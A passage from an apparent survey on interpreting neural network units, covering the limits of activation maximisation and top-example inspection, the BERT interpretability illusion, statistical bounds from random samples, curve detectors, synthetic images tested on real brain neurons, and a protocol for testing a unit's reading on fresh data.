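A different constraint can recover the weights. For the earlier unit with weights 3 and 4, limiting the length of the input to 1 gave the best input (0.6, 0.8) and an activation of 5. Multiplying that input by the activation gives the weights, (3, 4). Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation could make prediction reliable for such functions. Here the constraint makes the image more informative about the unit, contrary to the usual worry about regularisers.

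### Worst cases and trained units

The theorem shows that a misleading unit with the same extremes always exists, but not that training often produces one. It also measures a prediction by its largest error over all possible inputs, whereas most users care about errors on photographs.

Measuring the average error instead of the largest can change the answer. We can predict f₁ and f₂ by guessing 0.5 everywhere or by drawing a straight line between the lowest and highest points. Both methods have a largest error of 0.5. But if every x is equally likely, the average error for both functions is 0.375 with the constant guess and 0.25 with the line. The extremes therefore help prediction in this case, which a theorem about the largest error can't show.

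Geirhos and colleagues discuss the objection and reply that their counterexamples are simple functions that ordinary training could easily learn. For instance, a single neuron with a ReLU can compute f₁. But they accept that some of these functions may be much more likely than others, depending on the training data, and leave the question open.

People can predict some units' responses better than chance from synthetic images. Geirhos and colleagues explain that this is consistent with the theorem, because a person's assumptions may happen to suit a unit but would fail for another function with the same extremes, and the person can't know in advance which case applies. That argument covers all possible functions, but people achieved those scores on units from trained networks, which is some evidence that such units fit people's assumptions more often than the worst case would suggest.

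The researchers also tested whether units that are closer to linear are easier to understand. For 84 units of Inception V1, they ran activation maximisation starting from the 20 photographs that activated each unit most, and measured how sharply the gradient turned between steps. For a perfectly linear unit, it would not turn at all. Units whose gradient turned less at the start of the search were easier for people to predict (rank correlation −0.36). The relationship was weaker over all 512 steps, and there was none for another measure of linearity, how far the search path deviated from a straight line (0.02). Only one of several measures worked, so this is weak evidence, and Geirhos and his co-authors call it preliminary.

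Standard networks are not regular enough for the guarantee in the table. If both the pixels and the output range from 0 to 1, the guarantee is possible only if L is below 2. Adversarial examples show that changing each pixel by about one brightness level can alter a network's answer. If such a change moves a class probability by 0.5, L is above 100. Adversarial training should reduce L, which fits the finding that synthetic images were unusually helpful for a network trained this way.

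Users can also look at more than two extreme points. They can look at dataset examples, although two functions can also agree on any short list of strong examples and differ elsewhere. They can also look at inputs that excite the unit moderately. The functions x and x²⁰ have the same highest point, but x reaches an activation of 0.5 at x = 0.5, while x²⁰ reaches it at x ≈ 0.97. A method that samples images at several levels of activation, such as EnergyDPS from *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, could therefore reveal a difference that activation maximisation would miss.

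Such a method would still need the layer-by-layer check. *A Distributional View* treats images as faithful if they strongly activate the feature, but the synthetic images that Geirhos and colleagues tested were optimised for high activation and failed the check.

### Explore, but do not confirm

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it. They advise combining the images with other methods, including dataset examples, and running the check on any new visualisation method. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) likewise treats the images as a supporting tool, and suggests that people in experiments found them unhelpful partly because the images were shown alone.

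An essay from the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems gives the same advice because of how researchers develop these methods. They repeatedly adjust the program and keep the changes that make its images easier to understand. The essay compares this to trying different statistical analyses until one gives a significant result. Such an analysis can suggest an idea but can't test one, because the researcher would have kept trying if the result hadn't been significant.

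Researchers sometimes choose the settings for synthetic images by eye. Yosinski and colleagues chose four of 300 settings after looking at the images they produced. Geirhos and colleagues chose the number of steps for some of their pictures by eye, and note that there is no principled way to choose it.

The argument is strongest against the claim that networks learn features people can understand, because readable images are poor evidence for that claim if researchers rejected the settings that gave unreadable ones. The argument is weaker against a claim about one unit, such as that it responds to fur. Researchers can choose the settings on some units and apply them unchanged to others. If one new image then shows fur and another shows wheels, the difference comes from the units. But the settings may still have removed something else that excites a unit, and the essay suggests that the image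 shows only the most understandable part of what the unit does.

Exploration can still help when nobody knows where to start. In *Feature Accentuation*, a network classified a photograph of a barber's shop as a truck. Starting from that photograph and maximising the "truck" output produced an image that suggested the network had mistaken a wrinkled curtain for the side of a truck. Few people would have thought of the curtain without that image, and anyone can now test the idea by covering the curtain and running the photograph through the network again.

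## Do conclusions from example inputs hold for new data?

Researchers usually want to know how a unit will behave on data they haven't seen. The inference from example inputs to new data has four steps:

1. These inputs excite the unit most.
2. They share a property P, such as showing a beak.
3. So the unit detects P.
4. So it will respond to P, and only to P, in data nobody has looked at.

Step 1 is a measurement, but its result holds only for the collection searched. If the collection has no pictures of scissors, the search can't show that scissors excite the unit more than beaks do. Step 2 depends on the viewer's judgement. Nine photographs of beaks may also share feathers, sky and a blurred background, and people sometimes see patterns in inputs chosen at random. Step 3 assumes that the shared property caused the activations, but it may only occur alongside the cause.

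The strongest examples don't test either of the two claims in step 4. Suppose 1,000 of 50,000 images show a beak, and a unit is clearly active on 100 of them and on 400 images without beaks. If beaks produce its highest activations, the top nine images will all show beaks. But the unit is not clearly active on 90% of the beak images, and 80% of the images that clearly activate it have no beak.

An interpretation that correctly describes the top nine examples can still fail on new data, because those examples are few, extreme, and all from one source.

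### Extremes and the range below them

The nine highest-activating images out of 50,000 are the top 0.018%, and they contain no information about what produces moderate activations. The DINOv3 feature, for example, responded to tennis balls at its highest activations and to courts at lower ones, so its top images alone would not reveal the response to courts.

Tests of descriptions can have the same gap. Chiaburu and colleagues test their automated descriptions on five of the ten images that most strongly activate a feature and five random images, all from the dataset that supplied the examples. A description can score well if it separates the strongest images from those that barely activate the feature, even if it is wrong about images that activate it moderately.

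*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a better procedure for text. One model writes a description of a feature from up to ten of its strongest examples and five from each quarter of its nonzero activations. A second model uses the description to predict whether the feature is active in excerpts from separate articles. These include up to 50 examples from across the activation range and 50 random excerpts that do not activate the feature. A harder version replaces the random excerpts with ones that activate a similar feature.

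The result can also depend on which strong examples the describing model sees. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) measures this by drawing ten texts at random from the 100 that activate a feature most strongly, then scoring a new description based on them, and doing this five times. It also varies the collection of texts, which determines which features it can score at all. It concludes that such choices are the main source of variation in scores.

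### Crowding at the cut-off

Another way to choose examples is to keep every input with an activation above a cut-off m. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* analyses what this does to the selection. Let S(m) be the share of all inputs with activations above m. The share of the selected inputs that lie within δ of the cut-off is

1 − S(m + δ) / S(m)

The same formula gives the share of the selection that drops out if the cut-off rises by δ. For activations that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and δ = 0.1, the results are:

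| Cut-off | Inputs above it | Selected inputs within 0.1 of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 14% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 21% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 28% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 35% |

With a stricter cut-off, a larger share of the selected examples only just pass, so raising it slightly would remove many of them. It wouldn't add new ones, so the displayed examples change completely only if the researcher shows a few drawn at random from the selection. A list of the top nine is more stable in this respect, because extending it to ten adds one image and removes none.

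The paper compares a cut-off with the weighting that its EnergyDPS sampler aims for, where each input x counts in proportion to exp(βa(x)). The test uses points on a plane in four clusters, centred on (±2, ±2) with a standard deviation of 0.8. The activation depends only on a point's direction from the origin. It is 0 towards one cluster, 8 towards the opposite one and 4 towards the other two. The researchers adjusted both methods to give the same average activation:

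| Average activation | Method | Points above the cut-off that lie within 0.05 of it | Change in the selection if the average rises by 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Cut-off | 1.03% | 1.7% |
| 5 | Weighting | 1.01% | 1.3% |
| 6 | Cut-off | 1.40% | 3.2% |
| 6 | Weighting | 1.04% | 1.5% |
| 7 | Cut-off | 1.86% | 3.5% |
| 7 | Weighting | 0.83% | 1.9% |

The cut-off does worse in every comparison, but the effects are small. For an average of 7, the cut-off is about 4.7. If the selected points were spread evenly from there to 8, about 1.5% of them would lie within 0.05 of the cut-off, only slightly less than the actual 1.86%. Few points lie that close because a quarter of all points belong to the cluster with the highest activations, which is far above the cut-off.

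In the normal distribution, where high activations are rarer, the difference is large. With a cut-off of 2, the average activation of the selection is 2.37. Raising the cut-off enough to increase that average by 0.1 removes about 24% of the selection, while the same increase in the average changes only 4% of the weighted distribution. How much the choice of cut-off matters for a real unit therefore depends on how quickly its activations become rarer as they get higher, which researchers can check by plotting them.

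Weighting doesn't solve the problem for a finite collection, because a strong weighting again selects the images with the highest activations. If three images have activations of 10, 9 and 5, the first gets 73% of the weight with β = 1 and more than 99% with β = 5.

### Three hundred cases without an exception

A random sample avoids the selection of extremes and allows a numerical bound. Suppose a researcher draws 300 images at random from all those that activate a unit above some level, and every one shows a beak. If 1% of such images were exceptions, the chance of drawing none would be

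0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

The researcher can therefore be 95% confident that the exception rate is below about 1%. For n cases without an exception, the bound is roughly 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 such cases. One exception among 300 cases raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. For nine random images without an exception, the bound would be 28%. The nine strongest images give no bound because they aren't a random sample.

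This sample tests whether the unit responds only to beaks. To test whether it responds to beaks in general, the researcher would need to take a random sample of images with beaks and check how many activate the unit.

The calculation also assumes that the researcher chose the description before looking at the sample. If a program tries 3,000 descriptions on the same images and keeps the best, that one may fit by luck. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) derives guarantees for this situation by dividing the allowed probability of error by the number of candidate concepts. The same correction here raises the number of images needed from 300 to about 1,100. Drawing 300 new images after choosing the description would also work.

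These guarantees require the test cases to be independent draws from one source, and they apply only to that source. Suppose the unit also responds to the pointed fronts of certain trains, which appear in 0.5% of the activating images in a collection of holiday photographs. The sample of 300 could easily miss them. On images from a camera at a railway station, nearly every activation might come from a train, so the description "responds only to beaks" would almost always be wrong, even though the unit had not changed.

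### The interpretability illusion in BERT

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a clear case of this problem. They ran 624,712 sentences through the language model BERT. The sentences came from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence they recorded the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer computes for a special token representing the whole sentence, and they treated each number as a neuron.

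Among the Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. In the Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and described a historical event. In the novels, they described people taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Any one of these lists on its own would have suggested a simple meaning for the neuron.

To find out how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, some contained the top sentences for a random direction (a random weighting of the 768 numbers), and some contained random sentences. Two people judged each set. They knew which collection it came from, but not whether it contained top sentences or random sentences.

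| Sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average number of sentences that fitted a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

The patterns were real, since they were much rarer in the random sets. But they differed between collections, and each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. This average is probably based on few neurons. The paper describes the 25 as neurons, but they seem to be sets of sentences, with several sets for the same neuron, because the counts for the four collections add up to 25.

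#### Why the patterns appear

One of the three causes Bolukbasi and colleagues give is that each collection covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. A simple classifier could accurately identify which collection a sentence came from using the 768 numbers. The top sentences for any direction therefore come from different regions in different collections.

This explains why the patterns differ, but not why they appear at all. Bolukbasi and colleagues' explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore often lie close together and tend to share a topic, even if the direction has nothing to do with that topic. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists, and one question about a rap lyric appeared in 56 of the lists. However, the illusion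 persisted after the researchers removed the furthest 1% or even 10% of sentences.

The third cause is the annotators themselves. The most cautious found 0.56 patterns per set, and the most generous found 1.6.

Some meanings did carry over between collections. The researchers divided the sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only about 1.6% of pairs showed the same trend in all four collections. That is about 25 times as many as expected if the collections were unrelated, so these trends are probably general. But most trends found in one collection failed to hold in at least one of the others.

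#### How far the result reaches

The different patterns may partly reflect different levels of activation. The researchers compared each neuron's top ten activations in two collections and found that the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, every top sentence in one collection activated the neuron less than every top sentence in the other. A neuron could respond most strongly to songs and more weakly to dates, and the Wikipedia passages would show only the weaker response to dates. Printing the activations next to the examples would help reveal this.

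The study also covers only one model and mainly its last layer, where neurons were no easier to interpret than random directions. Conclusions about rarely active units, such as sparse autoencoder features, may hold better for new data.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may avoid the illusion because it studies neurons tied to one predicted word and takes examples from The Pile, a mixture of many text collections. Each set of top examples came from at least two of these collections. Drawing on as few as two gives only limited protection, and the paper acknowledges that a neuron's strongest examples could all come from a single collection.

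### Does synthesis avoid these problems?

*Feature Visualization* argues that activation maximisation "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". This is true in the simple case of a unit that responds to beaks and ignores the sky. An unconstrained search will add only beaks, whereas no number of photographs of beaks against the sky would show which of the two the unit responds to.

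The defence is weaker in practice because an image needs constraints to be readable, and constraints learned from photographs can reintroduce the sky. Synthetic images helped people no more than photographs did in the task with partly covered photographs, where isolating the cause should have been an advantage.

A search can also reach inputs missing from every collection. For example, optimised texts with famous people from the past activated a supposed "recent celebrities" feature more strongly. But a search can miss inputs that a collection contains. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes a system that writes texts to activate a given direction in a language model. For 512 sparse autoencoder features, the researchers compared the activation from the best of eight texts with the highest activation in 10 million tokens of existing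 text. The activations were comparable for most features, but for 11% of them the system's texts didn't activate the feature at all.

Synthesising inputs doesn't solve the problem of looking only at extremes, since a synthesised input is usually even more extreme than the top dataset examples. The theorem on maxima explains why we couldn't infer the unit's behaviour on other inputs even from a perfect search. *Feature Visualization* itself says that a big advantage of dataset examples is that they can come from the whole range of activations.

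A synthetic input depends less on the choice of collection. Synthesising an input for neuron 221 wouldn't produce songs or dates just because a researcher had picked Quora or Wikipedia. But the result still wouldn't show which kinds of sentence will activate the neuron in a new collection, because that also depends on what the collection contains.

### Descriptions and features on new data

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested descriptions or features on inputs from a different source. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to draw what a description said, then measured how often the new images activated the unit more strongly than 99% of the original photographs did. For units in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, 45% to 58% of the images passed this test, depending on which of six earlier methods produced the descriptions. This is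 far above the 1% expected for random photographs, but about half of the images that should have strongly activated the unit didn't.

Ji and colleagues' own method reached 86%. It groups a unit's top 20 images into clusters, describes each cluster separately, and then discards descriptions with below-average success on the generated images. Without this last step, it reached 73%. Some of that gain is automatic, because the method discards descriptions using the same measure that scores the rest. If three descriptions succeed for 90%, 50% and 10% of images, dropping the last raises the average from 50% to 70% without improving the other two.

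The test also shows only whether the unit responds to the described property, not whether it responds to anything else. Its results depend on the image generator too. Success rates were 9 to 14 percentage points lower for a network trained on satellite images than for a similar network trained on ordinary scenes. The generated images looked very different from real satellite images, so the descriptions may have been better than these rates suggest.

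The same approach works for text. In one example from *SAEExplainer* (2026), a feature's published description was about web development instructions. Texts written from that description didn't activate the feature at all, because it responded to a much narrower topic, the programming language Dart. Another feature's description mentioned third-person singular verbs, but the feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. These examples were chosen to show the strengths of the paper's own method, so they don't indicate how common such errors are.

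Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested features instead of descriptions. They looked for features of the language model Gemma 2 that indicate whether it can answer a question from the information given. Using 2,000 questions from one dataset, they found features that were right about 80% of the time on other questions from that dataset. Results varied widely on four other datasets. Several features worked well for simple equations and a few for questions about celebrities, but the features did badly on yes/no questions.

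Better features existed for some of these datasets, but the search on the original dataset had not picked them. Combining several features improved the results on the original dataset but not on the others. Heindrich and colleagues also trained a classifier on all the activations in the layer. It was more accurate on the original dataset, at about 90%, but just as unreliable on the others, so the difficulty isn't specific to sparse autoencoders.

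*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) made a similar comparison on eight datasets with altered inputs, such as translated texts or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Classifiers built from sparse autoencoder features generally did worse on the altered inputs than classifiers that used the layer's activations directly.

A change of data source can also affect the whole set of features. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* that a sparse autoencoder learns the directions in which activations vary on its training data, and that activations may vary in other directions on new data. Suppose a layer has two neurons, all training activations lie along (1, 0), and activations on text in another language lie along (0.6, 0.8). A feature that can only describe the direction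 (1, 0) misses 64% of the squared length of the new activations.

Lim and colleagues prove that this kind of loss grows with the distance between the old and new directions. Their remedy uses unlabelled examples of the new data to adjust the direction that each feature contributes to the layer, but leaves the feature's activations unchanged. The same inputs therefore excite the feature before and after the adjustment, so a researcher can't tell from example inputs whether the feature's effect on the model has changed.

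## How can a reading of a unit be tested?

An image that activates a unit can suggest what the unit responds to, but testing that idea requires inputs that weren't used to form it. In several published cases, researchers noticed something odd in synthetic images and then checked it on real data.

### From an odd image to an experiment

Nguyen and colleagues found some of these cases with DGN-AM, which searches for images using a generator trained on photographs. One case involved the captioning network LRCN. The images synthesised for the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch" contained no birds, and when the researchers erased the bird from a photograph, LRCN's caption still mentioned one. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a strong correlation between birds and branches, which could lie in the part that processes the image or the part that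 writes the sentence.

The edited photograph shows that LRCN doesn't need a bird, but not that the branch is the cause. For that, one would have to vary the bird and the branch separately. Suppose a unit has these activations for four versions of a photograph:

| | Branch | No branch |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | 8 | 1 |
| No bird | 7.5 | 0.5 |

Adding the branch raises the activation by 7 with or without the bird, while adding the bird raises it by only 0.5. Without the right-hand column, the results would be equally consistent with the unit responding to the sky. Erasing an object can leave traces, so it helps to compare the result with that of erasing something irrelevant of the same size.

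The second case was a version of LRCN that recognises 101 human activities in video. A convolutional network processes each frame, and a recurrent network combines the results in order. Nguyen and colleagues synthesised a 160-frame clip for each activity, but the frames didn't follow on from one another. The clips were weak evidence that LRCN doesn't use frame order, because the generator was trained on single photographs and nothing in it favoured smooth movement. They then shuffled the frames of real videos, which hardly changed the network's labels. This is much better evidence, because shuffling changes only the order of the frames.

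The survey's third example is a bug that swaps the colour channels of every image before it reaches the network. Accuracy might not reveal the bug, because the network trains and runs on the same wrong colours. To imitate it, Nguyen and his co-authors trained a network on recoloured photographs, and its synthetic images had the same wrong colours. The synthetic images show the wrong colours only if the search changes the array that the network receives. If the search starts before the faulty conversion, the program swaps the synthetic image's channels too, and the image looks normal. Swapping the channels back in a few photographs and measuring the accuracy again would confirm the bug.

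Other readings have not been tested. Early in a network's training, DGN-AM's images for its "swimming trunks" unit showed people against a blue sea. The trunks themselves appeared only after about 300,000 training steps. Running photographs of trunks on a plain background through the partly trained network would test whether the unit depended on the sea at that stage.

### Ten curve detectors

A much more thorough investigation concerns ten neurons in one layer of Inception V1. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, argue that each responds to curves of a particular orientation. They separate this into four claims:

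| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Curves excite the neuron, not something that accompanies them | Synthetic images; tracing activations to the layer below |
| Many kinds of curve excite it | Drawn curves of different sizes and colours |
| Nothing unrelated excites it | Photographs from the whole range of activations |
| Together the neurons cover all orientations | Rotated photographs and drawn curves |

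Every synthetic image for these neurons showed curves, even with a diversity term. This makes it unlikely that a neuron has two equally strong preferences, but a weaker second preference might not appear. The researchers therefore studied one neuron, 3b:379, using photographs randomly sampled from every level of activation. The photographs that activated it most had curves like those in the synthetic image. Those that activated it less had curves that were too flat or at a slightly wrong angle, and those with activations near zero mostly had straight lines or no arcs. Curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation produced the most negative values before the ReLU.

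Many of the photographs that activated the neuron most strongly showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To check, the researchers multiplied the activations in the layer below by the neuron's weights and synthesised an image from the result. The image showed the curved outlines. This check is partly circular, because the neuron's weights determine which patterns stand out. Plain drawn curves are better evidence because they contain no clock. Some of them raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, and changing their colour or filling them in made little difference.

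Angles served as near misses for the neuron's preferred curve. The neuron responded weakly when one arm of an angle lay along the curve, and more strongly when both arms approximated it. Rounding the corner raised the activation further. If the neuron responded to any shape with the right orientation, rounding should not have mattered so much.

Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing the activations. Nearly all the images that strongly activated the neuron had curves, but strong activations are rare, and most of the images he labelled as curves activated it weakly or not at all. The researchers attribute this partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves. They didn't report what share of all curves the neuron detects.

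Instead, they weighted each level of activation by its contribution to the average, which is the activation times its frequency. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55%. The choice of measure can change the result considerably. Suppose that 1% of images give a unit an activation of 20, and 95% of these show a curve. Another 10% give it an activation of 1, and 20% of these show a curve. Images showing a curve then make up 27% of the activating images but contribute 70% of the total activation.

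The remaining 45% for 3b:379 could include a second kind of response. The researchers found faint curves in many of the unlabelled images, but they used the same partly circular tracing. They also found that tiny changes to a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so the neuron is less dependable than its average behaviour suggests. The ten neurons also leave gaps between orientations, which other neurons with two preferred orientations help to fill.

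Drawn shapes can mislead too. In the next layer, a neuron that looked like a curve detector also responded to drawn curves at two other angles. Photographs suggested that this was because it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen from the side.

A follow-up, *Curve Circuits* (2021), tested an explanation of how curve neurons work. The researchers worked out the algorithm from the weights and built artificial curve neurons by hand. These responded to drawn curves of various sizes and orientations much as the originals did.

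### Images shown to living neurons

In an artificial network, the search maximises the same unit that the researcher later measures, so a high activation is expected. When the search uses a model of a brain cell, a failure can be easier to see, because the real cell won't respond if the image exploits a quirk of the model. Three teams published tests of this kind on real cells in 2019.

Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, worked with five awake mice:

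1. Show a mouse about 5,000 photographs and record more than 2,000 neurons in its primary visual cortex.
2. Overnight, train a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response to an image.
3. Choose 150 neurons and synthesise an image for each by regularised gradient ascent on the model.
4. On the following days, show these images to the same neurons, next to other images of equal brightness and contrast.

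The first row of the table covers all five mice and the other rows cover one. A Gabor is a small patch of blurred stripes, the pattern that these neurons should prefer according to many theories.

| Synthetic image compared with | Neurons | Stronger response to synthetic image | Significantly stronger | Significantly weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image from a linear model | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
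| Best Gabor | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, masked to the same size | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph without a mask | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The model's predictions for the synthetic images had an average correlation of 0.68 with the real responses. Many of the images contained corners, checkerboards or curved strokes instead of the simple stripes that the standard theory predicted.

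The researchers had chosen neurons with reliable and fairly predictable responses, so these figures may not hold for all neurons. The best photograph came from a set of only 5,000, and a larger set would probably contain one that excited the neuron more. When Walker and colleagues used each image as a linear filter, the synthetic image predicted the neuron's responses less well than the linear model's image did. The image that excites a neuron most can therefore be a poor summary of how the neuron responds to other images.

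In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) combined the generator from DGN-AM with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm requires no gradient, so they needed no model of the neuron. A monkey saw 40 images, each for a tenth of a second, while electrodes recorded from its inferior temporal cortex, a region that responds to complex objects. The program kept the codes of the ten images that produced the most firing, mixed and mutated codes to make 30 new ones, and repeated this for up to 250 rounds.

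Neurons' firing in response to the synthetic images changed significantly in 45 of 46 experiments in six monkeys, and the average increase ranged from 25 to 84 spikes per second between animals. Responses to a fixed set of reference images stayed about the same or fell slightly, so the neurons had not simply become more active. Responses to the best synthetic and best natural images differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the synthetic image produced the stronger response in all but one of these.

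Ponce and colleagues ran the search for one neuron on different days, and each run produced a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown area with dark spots. Two days after one run, they tested the neuron on 2,550 natural images, and five of the ten that drew the strongest responses showed a monkey's head and torso. This check is valuable because those images had not been used to choose the next round of the search. Another recording site responded slightly more to photographs of a masked and gowned animal carer than to the synthetic images made for it, although these looked somewhat like the carer. They also report that a new image's similarity to the synthetic ones helped predict the neuron's response.

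Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used a network model to create images that control neurons in V4, an intermediate visual area in primates. The images pushed firing beyond the levels that occur naturally. They also controlled many recording sites partly independently. This is a stricter test than exciting one site, because any image with strong contrast might excite them all.

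Later studies have extended these methods more than repeated the experiments. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, tested the generator method on units of artificial networks, where they could run far more experiments than in animals. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity and gaze behavior* (2021) applied the same method to more sites in the visual cortex. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) used the mouse procedure to study which changes to an image a neuron tolerates.

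Other recent studies examine more than the single image that activates a neuron most. According to *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026), most neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to images with little in common, such as a centipede, a truck and a bridge. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2025) used models of V1 and V4 neurons to search about 1.3 million photographs for those predicted to activate each neuron most and least.

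### Automated tests

Cammarata and his co-authors expected to spend a week studying the curve detectors, but they spent months. Because a network has thousands of units, researchers have begun to automate this work. A typical system collects inputs that strongly activate a unit, proposes a description, obtains new inputs that fit it, and measures the unit's response to them. Some systems then revise the description and repeat the process. Ji and colleagues cite an earlier example, MAIA, an AI agent that designs and runs such experiments in several rounds.

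Ji and colleagues' system tests descriptions on newly generated images, which can help distinguish between descriptions suggested by the same examples. For one ResNet-18 unit, the same strongly activating examples suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Only 26% of the images generated from the first description strongly activated the unit, compared with 98% for the second.

To find out whether the unit also responds to curly pasta, the system would need images that don't fit the description, including some that come close.

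A probe is a small classifier that learns to recognise a concept, such as "horse", from a layer's activations. *Probing the Probes* shows that a probe can do well on an ordinary test set even with no examples of the concept in its training data. The researchers collected images without horses that a probe had mistaken for horses, then trained a second probe to recognise those images. Across 148 concepts, probes trained this way recognised the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. Much of the ordinary probes' success could therefore come from things that usually accompany the concept. Images that a probe mistakes for the concept are good near misses to use when testing a reading.

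#### Changing a feature and redrawing the image

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, try to separate such accompanying properties by changing the feature itself. If h is a vision transformer's list of numbers for one patch of a photograph, and a sparse autoencoder feature has activation z in that patch and direction w, their program replaces h with

h′ = h + (γ − 1) · z · w

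where γ = 0 removes the feature, γ = 1 leaves the patch unchanged and γ = 2 doubles the feature. For h = (4, 5), z = 5 and w = (0.6, 0.8), the result is (1, 1) for γ = 0 and (7, 9) for γ = 2. The program changes only the patches where the feature is most active. A separate network, trained to turn patch representations back into images, then draws the result.

In one case, strong and weak dataset examples suggested that a feature responded to pale tail feathers, but it could also have been responding to the bird's pose or to flight. Increasing the feature turned the tail white, which supported the colour reading.

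To test whether such pictures help prediction, they gave a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, different kinds of evidence about 1,000 features. For each feature, the language model predicted which photograph in each of five new pairs had the higher activation. The vision model represented the two photographs in a pair similarly overall, but the feature's activation differed strongly between them. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for features of DINOv3.

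| Evidence | NABirds | CUB (birds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Strong examples | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Strong and weak examples | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| Strong and weak examples, plus redrawn images | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

The redrawn images added one to two points on birds and cars but slightly lowered the score on ImageNet. With a second vision model, SigLIP 2, they raised scores on all four datasets by 0.4 to 1.6 points. Weak examples usually helped much more. Some of that gain may come from elimination, the strategy that Colin and colleagues found in people.

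The redrawn images are also imperfect evidence. When Gu and colleagues checked their changes, the feature's response moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. For features of the token that summarises the whole image, which they changed through several patch features, it did so 87.0% of the time. The drawing network is also a learned model of images, so it might add details that usually accompany a feature. Measuring the feature again in each redrawn image would at least identify the cases where the intended change failed.

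### A short protocol

Suppose the images that activate a unit most strongly all show beaks. The following steps test whether the unit detects beaks, and they address the main gaps in inferring this from a few strong examples. Testing whether the network uses the unit to recognise birds would also require changing the unit's activation and measuring the effect on the network's output.

1. State the prediction before looking at any new images, with numbers that could prove it wrong. For example, the activation will exceed 5 for at least 90% of images with a visible beak and for at most 5% of images without one.
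2. Draw fresh images at random from every level of activation, including zero, and have someone label them without seeing the activations. When calculating overall rates, weight each level by how common it is. Draw a separate random sample of images with beaks, because a sample chosen by activation may contain few of the beaks that the unit misses.
3. Include near misses, such as thorns, pencil tips, open scissors and birds facing away from the camera. Images without beaks that an earlier test mistook for beaks are especially useful.
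4. Change the suspected cause alone. Erase the beak but keep the bird, then add a beak to an image that has none. Make an edit of the same size elsewhere in each image, to measure the effect of editing.
5. Repeat the test on a dataset from another source without adjusting the description or the cut-off. If the prediction fails there, limit the claim to the first kind of data or revise it, and test any revised claim on images that nobody used to revise it.
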